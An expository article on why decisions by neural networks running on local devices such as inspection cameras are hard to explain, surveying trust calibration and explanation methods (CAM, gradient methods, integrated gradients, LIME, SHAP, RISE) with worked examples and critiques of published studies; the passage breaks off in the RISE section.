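# Explainability and User Trust in AI That Decides on Local Devices

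## How a device decides locally and why its reasons are hidden

Cameras, cars, factory machines and household products increasingly run neural networks on their own hardware and act on the result without waiting for a person or a remote server. Engineers call such hardware an edge device because it sits at the edge of the network, where the data are collected, and call one run of a trained model an inference. Research on explainability asks how to give people a usable account of why a model produced a particular output, while research on trust in automation asks when people depend on a machine and when they should. Both fields are relevant to edge devices, which often give the person affected by a decision only the outcome and have limited capacity to produce an explanation.

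*Tiny Machine Learning for High Accuracy Product Quality Inspection* (Albanese, Nardello and colleagues, 2023) describes an inspection station built for a maker of injection-moulded plastic parts, which installed it on about a dozen of its machines for a long trial. A belt carries each part past a distance sensor. When the sensor detects the part, a gateway (a second small computer, which also drives the belt) stops the part. Three cameras then photograph it, one from above to catch errors of shape and two from the sides to catch stains and wrong colours.

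Each camera then processes its own picture. It finds the outline of the part, crops the image around it, scales the result to 160 by 160 pixels and blacks out the background. The pixel values go into a convolutional neural network, a model that slides small grids of learned numbers, called weights, across the image and repeats the operation on the output of each layer. The network produces a score, and a fixed threshold determines whether the part is classed as conforming or defective. The camera sends this class to the gateway, which either restarts the belt or fires a plunger that knocks the part off. None of these steps needs a person. For the top camera, the whole computation takes 240 milliseconds, about half of it for preparing the picture.

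People choose the threshold, and it can be very simple. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a circuit at the sensor that checks street images for a crossing by subtracting 477 from the network's score and checking whether the result is positive or negative. Results near zero count as "not sure". Designers can also put more than a threshold between score and action. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that Bosch uses in series production to inspect fuel injector needles. A network marks possible defects, the software drops any mark with a confidence below 0.50, and ten written rules on size, location and number determine whether the remaining marks matter. Along the needle's sealing line, the rules allow one mark smaller than 18 by 18 pixels but not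 two. In a test of 380 needles, rejecting every needle with any mark would have thrown out 57.6% of the sound ones. The rules cut that to 10.9%, and both methods caught all 104 bad needles. The test ran on a workstation with a graphics card, not on small hardware. When the system rejects a needle, people can read the rule it applied but not why the network made the marks that triggered the rule.

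### The hardware

The factory's cameras run on microcontrollers, which are complete computers on one chip, slow and cheap, often with no operating system. The boards that *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) lists have between 256 and 1,024 kilobytes of working memory and draw power on the scale of milliwatts. Power figures vary a good deal because authors define the field differently. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's smallest branch by a power budget under 1 milliwatt, while the camera in the plastics factory draws 0.8 watts when active.

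Memory is the tighter limit. Le and colleagues report that MobileNetV2, a standard network for phones, needs 1.7 megabytes of working memory even with its numbers stored in eight bits, several times what a typical microcontroller has. Albanese and colleagues started from a narrow version of that network, removed three of its seventeen blocks, deleted half of the remaining weights and stored the rest in eight bits instead of 32, a step called quantisation. Deleting weights and quantisation cut the working memory from 1,490 kilobytes to 381 and lowered accuracy on the top camera's test images from 99.5% to 98.9%. Some image sensors now have a built-in neural network accelerator. In *TinyGLASS*, Bonazzi, Sutter and colleagues (2026) ran a defect detector inside a Sony sensor with 8 megabytes of memory, at 20 images a second and 4 millijoules per inference. The sensor can output a grid of anomaly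 scores instead of the picture.

A single-board computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, runs a full operating system and has gigabytes of memory. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Edge Intelligence*, list up to 8 gigabytes for the Raspberry Pi 4 and 2 to 4 watts for Google's Coral board; boards with stronger accelerators draw up to 25 watts. The larger computers in vehicles process images from several cameras at once, with memory on the order of gigabytes to tens of gigabytes and power draw on the order of tens to hundreds of watts. These differences matter because any method that computes explanations needs some of the same memory and processing time as the model, so a method that runs in a car may be too demanding for a doorbell.

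### Three sources of opacity

People call all of these systems black boxes, but the word covers three separate obstacles with separate remedies.

One is the computation itself. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after replacing negative sums with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the learned weights and b is a learned constant. The factory network has 117,457 non-zero weights, far fewer than the 60 million of ResNet-152 or the 138 million of VGGNet, two well-known image networks that Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues cite in *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems*. Anyone with the file could read every weight, but this would not explain a decision, because no single weight stands for "missing pin" or "stain". A missing pin slightly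 changes many of the products of weights and inputs, and these changes add up to a different score. Compressing a network to fit on a chip does not make it legible, and the engineers who trained it can read it no better than the factory's staff can. Researchers have tried to get around this by drawing heat maps over the image, querying the model many times with altered inputs, and building models that decide through named steps.

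Secrecy, by contrast, hides a model only from outsiders. Bosch, for example, does not disclose the code or training images for its needle inspection. *A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) lists undisclosed architectures and training data among the reasons users hesitate to use edge AI. The buyer of a camera owns the chip that stores the model's weights but may still be unable to read them, because makers can lock the chip's memory. A contract or law can remove this secrecy, but the buyer then gets only a printout of the model.

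The last obstacle is that the device overwrites its own intermediate results. A network produces a long series of values between the pixels and the score, and these are the closest thing to a trace of how it reached the score. Engineers on Google's TensorFlow (2020) project, which makes software for running networks on phones and small devices, gave an example in which storing every intermediate result separately would take about 26 megabytes. Their software instead reuses the memory once a result is no longer needed. In a network shaped like a simple chain, two blocks of memory are enough, because each layer reads from one block and writes to the other, replacing values that are no longer needed. Chung (2021), replying to a developer in *How to save model's tensors after getting inference results*, wrote that the software guarantees access only to the input and the output after a run.

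An engineer who has the same picture and the same model can repeat the run on a desktop computer and keep everything the device discarded. The TensorFlow documentation describes an experimental setting for this, but it also turns off the default accelerated routines, so the repeated run may not compute the result in quite the same way as the original. A larger problem is that the engineer needs the picture, which a device that runs locally has often discarded too.

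### What a server would have kept

If the factory had sent its pictures to a server, the server's operator could have logged each one with its score, passed doubtful ones to a larger model or a person, and known which version of the model had produced the score. A local device offers none of this unless somebody builds it in. In *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026), a Raspberry Pi monitors a conveyor belt for tears and sends out only alerts and some accompanying data, so a tear that the model misses leaves no trace. Wang and colleagues point out that updating a large fleet of devices is harder than updating one server. Two cameras of the same make may therefore run different models on the same day, and anyone investigating a complaint must first establish which model was running.

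Designers accept these losses for four reasons set out by Le and colleagues: short and predictable delay, operation without a connection, savings on sending video, and privacy. How much each reason matters depends on the job. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly three metres in a tenth of a second, so delay is decisive. The moulding machines in the plastics factory take about 20 seconds to produce 16 parts, or more than a second each, which is normally enough time for a round trip to a server. Albanese and colleagues mention delay, but their stronger arguments are the price of cloud-based inspection and the effect of a lost connection on the production line.

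Protecting privacy makes decisions harder to explain afterward. A household camera that never sends pictures off the device protects the people in them, but this also prevents anyone from later checking what the model processed. Storing pictures on the device for a limited time is a compromise, but it uses memory.

### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How much a missing explanation matters depends on who carries out the decision. A model advises when its output goes to a person who then acts, such as an inspector who sees a part flagged on a screen. It acts under supervision when the device carries out the decision while a person watches and can stop or reverse it in time, as when a driver monitors a car that steers itself within its lane. It acts alone when the action takes effect before anyone can step in.

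One product can do more than one of these. The software in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) sorts surface defects and may accept, rework or reject a piece automatically only if the model's confidence in its top class is at least 0.90 and at least 0.10 higher than in the second-best class. Of 270 test samples, 237 fell short of the 0.90 limit and went to human review, including the two that the model got wrong. The model acted only as an adviser on those 237, while the other 33 could have gone through without a person.

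How closely people can supervise a device also depends on how fast it decides. Vision Systems Design's *Federal Package Uses Smart Camera System to Inspect Deodorant Products* describes self-contained cameras that check 100 containers a minute and trigger an air cylinder to push the bad ones off the line. Staff connected a laptop so that they could check on the system from time to time. At 0.6 seconds a container, they can't step in to save an individual container, but they can notice that the cameras are rejecting too many and change the settings. The system therefore handles each container unsupervised, and staff oversee it only over the course of a shift. An explanation that arrives after a container is rejected helps only with that longer-term oversight.

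### Explanation, trust and reliance

Here, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced a particular output. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its working directly, as with a short list of rules. Vermesan and colleagues make much the same distinction, and treat explanation as the fallback where a model is too complex to be interpretable. A person who follows a rule sees the decision itself, whereas an explanation is produced alongside the decision and can be wrong about it.

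Trustworthiness is likewise a property of the system, covering how reliable, stable and secure it is, while trust is an attitude of the person using it. The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's output, leaving it alone or overriding it. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes too long, and workload or self-confidence can change what people do without changing their trust. Asking people how much they trust a camera therefore does not measure whether they follow its output. A device that acts alone may give no output to follow, in which case relying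 on it means leaving it switched on and not checking the bin.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". They use a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how it affects the people who work with the machine. Lee and See give examples of the first two. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

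Disuse often begins with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who forget how rare the fault is. In the plastics factory, the top camera's test set held 451 defective images and 412 sound ones. The network missed no defects, and the published percentages imply that it wrongly rejected about nine sound images, so 98% of its rejections were correct. Suppose that only one part in a hundred is defective on the real line. Out of 1,000 parts, the camera would reject all 10 defective ones and, at the same error rate, about 22 sound ones, so about two thirds of the rejected parts would be sound. An operator who sorts through them would have good reason to think the camera works badly, even though the network's error rates have not changed.

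Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how well the system performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also consider how finely trust follows capability. An operator whose trust hardly changes when the lens gets dirty has trust with poor resolution, and one who trusts the top camera about shapes but doubts the side cameras about stains has trust with high functional specificity. Calibration is harder for a single decision. Someone who knows that the camera is right 98.9% of the time on test images can have a reasonable level of trust in it overall and still not know which parts in the bin are sound. To judge that, they need information about each part, which designers have mostly tried to supply with explanations or confidence scores.

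## Heat maps computed on the device

Most explanations of an image model's decision are attributions, which score each region of the picture by how much it contributed to the output. The scores form a heat map when drawn over the picture in colour. If the camera in the plastics factory rejects a part, the map might highlight the corner where a pin is missing, and an inspector could check that corner first. Some methods for computing these maps add a little arithmetic to an inference that the device performs anyway, while others repeat the inference hundreds of times.

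### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the cheapest of the common methods. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and it exploits the way many image networks end. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid covers the whole picture, and a high value in a cell means that a pattern the network has learned to detect is present in that region. The network averages each feature map into one number, multiplies the average by a learned weight for the class in question, and adds up the products:

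score = b + Σₖ wₖ · average(Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is feature map number k, wₖ is the weight that links it to the class, and b is a constant. The order of averaging and adding makes no difference to the result, so the network could just as well weight and add the feature maps cell by cell and take the average afterwards. The grid it would have before averaging is the class activation map:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(x, y)

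Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each two cells by two, and computes a score for "defective". One map has an 8 in the bottom right cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 1. The other has a 4 in the top left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −1. Their averages are 2 and 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1, leaving out b. The activation map has 8 at the bottom right, −4 at the top left and zeros in the other two cells, and these also average to 1. The bottom right cell therefore adds 2 to the score, and the top left cell subtracts 1.

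That exactness holds only for networks that compute the score directly from the averages. The map is also coarse. If a 224 by 224 pixel picture is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a missing pin smaller than that appears as a blob. The blob can show an inspector that the corner mattered, but not whether the network reacted to the missing pin or to a shadow next to it.

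### Fitting the map into memory

A CAM needs one forward pass, the same run that turns a picture into a score. The weights are already in the model file, and the feature maps are computed just before the end of the run, but TensorFlow's software normally reuses their memory. On microcontrollers, a planner lays out that memory before the first inference, as *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) describes. A developer can keep the feature maps by declaring them an output of the model.

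Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, estimated whether there would be room. They assumed a microcontroller with a Cortex-M7 processor and 512 kilobytes of working memory. They set aside 64 for the system, 64 for the program's own scratch space and 200 for the model:

512 − 64 − 64 − 200 = 184 kB

Their network, MobileNetV3-Small, ends in feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. They put the extra memory for a CAM at 27.56 kB, the size of 576 such maps at one byte per cell (7 × 7 × 576 = 28,224 bytes). The CAM would therefore use about 15% of the spare memory.

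The 200 kB for the model is a preset value, not a measurement, and it looks low. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 147 kB before the first layer has written any output. The conclusion probably still holds, because memory use in such a network peaks in the early layers, where the grids are large, and that space is free again by the time the device computes the CAM.

A test on a real microcontroller gave a similar result. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (Ellis, 2026) describes a classroom system built around an ESP32-S3, a chip sold on a board with a camera for about $15. Its network has 20,595 parameters and tells a cup, a pen and an empty background apart in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The chip fills each cell of a 29 by 29 grid with the highest value among eight feature maps, then sends the grid to a laptop, which draws it in colour. The chip runs 6.3 inferences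 a second, and sending the map lowers that by about 0.2, which adds roughly 5 milliseconds, or 3%, to the 159 milliseconds each inference takes.

Ellis uses the heat map to find out which parts of the image the network relies on. A student holds the cup in front of the camera and watches whether the bright area follows it. If the bright area stays on something else, such as a shiny patch of table, the training pictures need more varied backgrounds. This works as a rough check, but Ellis goes too far in treating a bright area on the cup as confirmation that the network has learned to recognize the cup. The heat map leaves out the class weights, so a cell lights up whenever any feature map is strong there, even if that pattern lowers the predicted class's score. This would be easy to fix. The last layer of this network has a separate weight for every cell and class, so the chip already computes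 each cell's exact contribution to the score and would only have to store it.

Ellis gives no energy figure. Somvanshi and colleagues define energy per inference as inference time multiplied by average power, and *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* cites measurements by Banbury and colleagues in which 400 small image classifiers drew almost the same power on boards with Cortex-M processors. If the ESP32 behaves similarly, a map that adds 3% to the time adds about 3% to the energy. That is a small increase for a battery-powered camera, and the device can reduce it further by computing the map only when it rejects something.

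### Gradients

Many networks have more layers between the last feature maps and the score, so the CAM formula doesn't hold for them. Gradients work for almost any network. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel, written ∂score/∂xᵢ, measures how much the score would change if pixel i changed slightly. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the whole picture, so the device has to compute it for each new picture. In a model that only multiplies pixels by fixed weights and adds the results, it would always equal the pixel's weight.

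The device computes the heat map with a backward pass, which starts at the score and works towards the picture, multiplying by the weights of each layer in turn. One pass gives the gradients of all pixels, so it takes far less computation than changing pixels one at a time. The obstacle is the step max(0, ·), which replaces negative sums with zero. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, explains that the backward signal may pass through such a unit only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. The device must therefore keep a record of which inputs were positive, but inference software saves memory by overwriting such values.

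*Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) describes a way to reduce the memory a device needs to compute a heat map. Software for training networks stores every intermediate value, because training uses them to adjust the weights. For the paper's test network, which classifies pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 3.4 megabits (about 425 kilobytes), most of the memory of a typical microcontroller. A heat map does not require all these values. For each max(0, ·) unit, Bhat and colleagues stored only one bit, recording whether its input was positive. For each place where the network shrinks a grid by passing on the largest of four neighbouring values, they stored two bits, recording which of the four it was. This took 24.7 kilobits (about 3 kilobytes) in total, 137 times less than storing every value.

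The saving comes partly from their design, because the network they list applies max(0, ·) only once, near its end. Many networks apply it after every convolution, which would add a modest amount, about 12 kB, with four convolutions of this size. The size of the gradient map is a harder limit. The map has a value for every colour of every pixel, so for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels it takes 294 kB at two bytes per value, more than the 184 kB that Dehghani and colleagues had free.

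Two variants, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, treat negative values differently. DeconvNet ignores the signs from the forward pass and removes negative signals on the backward pass, so it doesn't need the bits for max(0, ·). Guided backpropagation uses the forward-pass signs and also removes negative signals on the backward pass, and it produces sharper pictures. According to *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), both methods can fail to highlight areas of the picture that count against the class. An inspector who wants to know why a camera passed a defective component may need to see those areas.

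Grad-CAM combines gradients with activation maps. It takes the last feature maps, as CAM does, but replaces the learned weights with average gradients:

aₖ = average over all cells of ∂score/∂Aₖ(x, y)

M(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ aₖ · Aₖ(x, y))

The backward pass can stop at the last feature maps, so for that pass the device needs to store only the values computed after them. In a network that computes the score directly from the averages, the gradient is the learned weight divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, except that it scales the values differently and sets negative ones to zero. In the example with four cells, it would keep the cell with 8 and set the cell with −4 to zero.

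Dehghani and colleagues list Grad-CAM as a method for a larger host computer rather than a microcontroller, which is too strict for some networks. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), who studied Grad-CAM on programmable chips, traced its slowness to software that derives the gradient formula again on every run. They derived the formula once, when compiling the model, which cut the extra time for an explanation from more than twice that of an inference to less than a hundredth of it. Their network was a small version of ResNet-18. Standard ResNets end in an average and one layer of weights, so the gradients are constants, which probably explains much of the gain.

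### Integrated gradients

Plain gradients fail when a score has levelled off. Suppose a model's score for "stained" rises with the size of the stain until the stain is large enough, then stays flat. For a large stain, the gradient is zero because a slightly bigger or smaller stain would not change the score, even though the stain is the whole reason for it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this as a failure of sensitivity. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define sensitivity as the requirement that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

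Integrated gradients meet this requirement by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts from a baseline that stands for "nothing there", often a black picture, and ends at the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's output, x the picture, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from the baseline to the picture. For example, a model with a single input might have an output that equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At an input of 2, the plain gradient is zero. Along the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the pixel scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline.

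The integral is slow to compute because software approximates it by adding up gradients at many points along the path, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, give 200 to 1,000 points as typical. They noticed that most of these points contribute little. In one of their examples, the model's confidence reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and rose only to 0.89 over the rest. Their method first measures the confidence at a few points, then places more steps where it changes quickly and fewer where it is flat. On a desktop graphics card, it reached the same accuracy 2.6 to 3.6 times faster, but it still needs dozens of passes for each picture.

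The methods called LIME and SHAP, which query the model with many altered inputs, are similarly expensive but don't need access to its inside.

### Faster hardware

Designers have also tried to speed up the computation. Bhat and colleagues designed circuits to run their gradient method on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture. The backward pass mostly repeats the multiplications of the forward pass with the weights rearranged, so the same circuits can do both. On the smallest of three chips, an inference takes 43.53 milliseconds without a heat map and 66.75 with one. On the largest, the times are 15.32 and 26.37 milliseconds. The map thus adds between about half and three quarters to the time. These times come from simulations of the finished circuit rather than measurements on a physical chip. On the smallest chip, the design with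 heat maps also uses 99% of the logic cells, compared with 72% without, so little else would fit on the chip.

Integrated gradients are far from practical on such a chip. At 66.75 milliseconds a step, 200 steps would take more than 13 seconds. Even if the uneven steps saved as much time as they did on the graphics card, one explanation would take nearly 4 seconds. The moulding machines in the plastics factory turn out a part about every second, so a chip like this could explain an occasional reject but not every part.

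A purpose-built chip can do much better on simpler maps. *A 26.55TOPS/W Explainable AI Processor with Dynamic Workload Allocation* (2023), from the Korean university KAIST, notes that chips for inference or training handle explanations inefficiently and presents one designed for the task. The manufactured chip generates 367 heat maps a second for ResNet-34, a mid-sized image network, and compresses and prunes them to save space. A maker of cheap cameras is unlikely to add a special chip for explanations alone, though the same circuits may in time become part of ordinary accelerators.

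To avoid special hardware, Pan and Mishra rewrote integrated gradients and two other methods as matrix operations that run on tensor processing units, Google's chips for matrix arithmetic. They report explanations 39 times faster on average, with 69 times better energy efficiency, than earlier accelerators. However, the chip they describe has 65,536 multipliers, so it belongs in a data centre. Bhat and colleagues had already objected that an earlier version of this work relied on server chips that use too much power for edge devices.

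Approximate arithmetic also speeds up computation. Tensor processing units use 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and Bhat and colleagues used 16-bit numbers for values, weights and gradients. As with quantisation, shorter numbers save memory but introduce rounding errors. These errors may matter more for a gradient than for a class, because a small error seldom changes which class ranks first but can change the order of two pixels. Bhat and colleagues do not compare their heat maps with maps computed at full precision.

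More memory and a full operating system make this easier. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, timed explanations on a Raspberry Pi 4B, an Nvidia Jetson Nano and an Intel NUC, a miniature desktop computer. Explanations made on the device took 127 milliseconds on average, but this figure combines the three machines and several methods, from Grad-CAM to LIME. A nearby server took 68 milliseconds. Singh and Roy's own system took 42 because in 72% of cases it reused the stored explanation of a similar picture with the same prediction. In those cases, the user receives an explanation of a different picture. The system also needs a network connection, which local inference was meant to avoid.

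One way to get finer maps with less computation is to use activations from more layers of the forward pass. In *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) measure how informative the activations are at each scale, before the network shrinks the grid further, and merge the results into one map. They had phones, robots and low-cost industrial devices in mind. Because the method needs no backward pass, a device could take each measurement while the layer's output is still in memory.

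### Comparing 67 versions of a map

A heat map that fits on the device and arrives in time is useful only if it marks the regions the network used. Dehghani and colleagues tested this with deletion and insertion scores. If a map marks the right regions, removing them should sharply lower the model's score for its chosen class, and restoring them should bring the score back up.

They trained MobileNetV3-Small to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses and held back 2,004 pictures for testing. Each picture is divided into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which the heat map ranks by importance. For deletion, the software blurs the squares in 20 steps, the most important ones first, and records the class score D(u) after blurring a fraction u of the picture. For insertion, it starts from a fully blurred picture and restores the squares in the same order, recording I(u). The two results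 are the areas under the curves:

deletion = ∫₀¹ D(u) du (lower is better)

insertion = ∫₀¹ I(u) du (higher is better)

Dehghani and colleagues add a third measure, the average drop in the score during deletion. They rescale each measure so that the worst of the tested maps gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the three into a single faithfulness score, which they call fidelity. A score of 0.94 therefore means that a map is close to the best of those tested, not that it is 94% correct. The third measure adds almost no new information, because the average drop is the starting score minus the average score during deletion. In the published results, the average drop and the deletion result always add up to about 2.305. The combined score therefore in effect counts deletion twice and insertion once.

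The software measures the stability of the heat maps separately. It shifts each picture by up to six pixels, adds faint noise, computes the map again and compares it with the original, using a standard measure of image similarity in which 1 means identical. It does this three times per picture. Even a perfect map would score slightly below 1, because a heat map should move when the lesion moves.

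The 67 configurations are almost all variations on the CAM: shrunk to fewer cells, reduced to the strongest cells, turned into black and white at some threshold, or a mixture of these. Many coincide. Shrinking a 7 by 7 grid to 7, 8, 9 or 10 cells a side leaves it as it was, for example, and the published formulas yield at most 54 different maps. These results show the pattern:

| Version of the map | Faithfulness | Stability |
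|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM, 7 by 7 cells | 0.9397 | 0.82 |
| Strongest 22 of the 49 cells | 0.9209 | 0.66 |
| Black and white, threshold 0.5 | 0.7840 | 0.83 |
| Shrunk to 4 by 4 cells | 0.6042 | 0.88 |
| Black and white, threshold 0.9 | 0.5100 | 0.93 |
| Strongest cell only | 0.4477 | 0.94 |
| Shrunk to a single cell | 0.0502 | 1.00 |

The plain map is the most faithful, tied only with the versions identical to it. The single-cell map is perfectly stable but nearly worthless, because one cell stretched over the picture gives every pixel the same colour, whatever the camera sees. It also ranks all 196 squares equally, so the software blurs them in an arbitrary order. A stability score measures only whether the map changes, and removing a map's content is the surest way to keep it from changing. A manufacturer who advertised "stable explanations" based on such a score would have shown very little.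 The problem is reading stability alone, since the steadier map is still preferable among maps that are about equally faithful.

The same problem affected the automatic part of the study. Dehghani and colleagues discarded a map if another map was at least as good on faithfulness, stability and cost, and clearly better on at least one of them. Single-cell maps passed this filter for all three kinds of user because no map can have a stability above 1. Requiring a minimum faithfulness before comparing maps would have removed them.

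They also used language models to help choose the heat maps. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed methods for each kind of user, fixed rules removed those that would not fit on the chip, and GPT-4.1 mini picked from the maps that passed the filter. It chose the plain CAM for clinicians, and the plain CAM together with a black-and-white version at a threshold of 0.6 for the other two kinds of user. For clinicians, the rules already required the most faithful map, with ties going to the one that needed the least computation, so a sorting routine would have worked as well.

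The researchers did not test these methods on a microcontroller. They measured the times in their own computing environment, where processing 16 images took 43 to 45 milliseconds, including inference, and converting a map to black and white added about 0.01 milliseconds. The memory figures are estimates, and some are doubtful. For example, the study lists 9 kB for the shrunken maps instead of 27.56 kB, but the device must hold the full feature maps before it can shrink them.

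The classifier is also a weakness, because it was right on 66.77% of the test pictures. About 666 of the 2,004 heat maps therefore explain a wrong diagnosis. Deletion and insertion scores do not reflect these errors, because they are calculated for whichever class the model predicted. A map that identifies exactly the pixels behind a wrong diagnosis still gets a top score. Dehghani and colleagues did not compare the maps with outlines of the lesions or show them to clinicians, so it remains unknown whether a doctor could use them to tell wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

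## Explanations that query the model many times

Heat-map methods use values from inside the network, which a buyer or an outside investigator often cannot read. Other methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. Software repeatedly alters the input, runs the model and records how the score changes. Anyone who can feed inputs to a device and read its output can do this, even if the maker has locked the chip. However, each explanation takes hundreds or thousands of inferences, whereas a class activation map needs only one.

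### Fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that a simple formula may describe a complicated model well near a single input, even if it fails elsewhere. For a picture, the software first finds patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture with random patches greyed out and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a surrogate model, which is a sum with one coefficient per patch:

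g(z) = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is grey. The software chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted error over all copies:

error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

f(z) is the model's score for a copy, D is the distance between that copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest coefficients, up to ten in the picture examples.

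The greyed-out copies can make the explanation misleading. In the plastics factory, a grey patch over a sound pin might raise the defect score because it resembles a missing pin. The coefficient would then partly describe how the network reacts to grey patches. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole picture, which no choice of patches can explain. The copies are also generated at random, so a second run can give different coefficients.

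Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about 10 minutes.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the input features, such as sensor readings, and the payoff is the model's score. Each feature receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the readings could become known:

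φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over every combination that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the readings in S are known.

Suppose a pump has sensors for temperature and vibration, and a model estimates its risk of failure. The estimated risk is 0.1 with neither reading, 0.3 with temperature alone, 0.2 with vibration alone and 0.9 with both. Temperature adds 0.2 if it is included first and 0.7 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Vibration adds 0.1 or 0.6, so its value is 0.35. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model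 changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these conditions.

Most models cannot run with a reading missing, so the software substitutes values from other recordings and averages the resulting scores. If it ignores how the readings are related, it may combine a motor at full speed with a current of zero. The explanation then depends partly on how the model responds to states that never occur.

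The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Ten sensors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a device that runs one 50-millisecond inference per combination needs 51 seconds to evaluate them all. Twenty sensors would take over 14 hours. If the software runs each combination 100 times, filling in the omitted sensors' values from a different recording each time, ten sensors take about 85 minutes.

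Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it used every combination:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of combinations of size |S|. With ten sensors, a combination of one sensor counts 70 times as much as a combination of five, because very small and very large combinations best isolate a single sensor's effect.

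Sampling helps most when there are many features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, tested several estimators on three datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features. To match FastSHAP's accuracy, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations, while the most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. If each evaluation takes 50 milliseconds, Kernel SHAP would take 60 to 100 seconds and the sampling method 10 to 25 seconds.

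### Random masks

For pictures, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, skipped the surrogate model. Their software switches the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid into a mask with soft edges and lays it over the picture. After many masks, the importance of a pixel is roughly the model's average score over the copies in which that pixel was visible:

importance(p) ≈ 1/(N · m) · Σᵢ f(copyᵢ) · maskᵢ(p)

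N is the number of masks and m is their average brightness, here one half.

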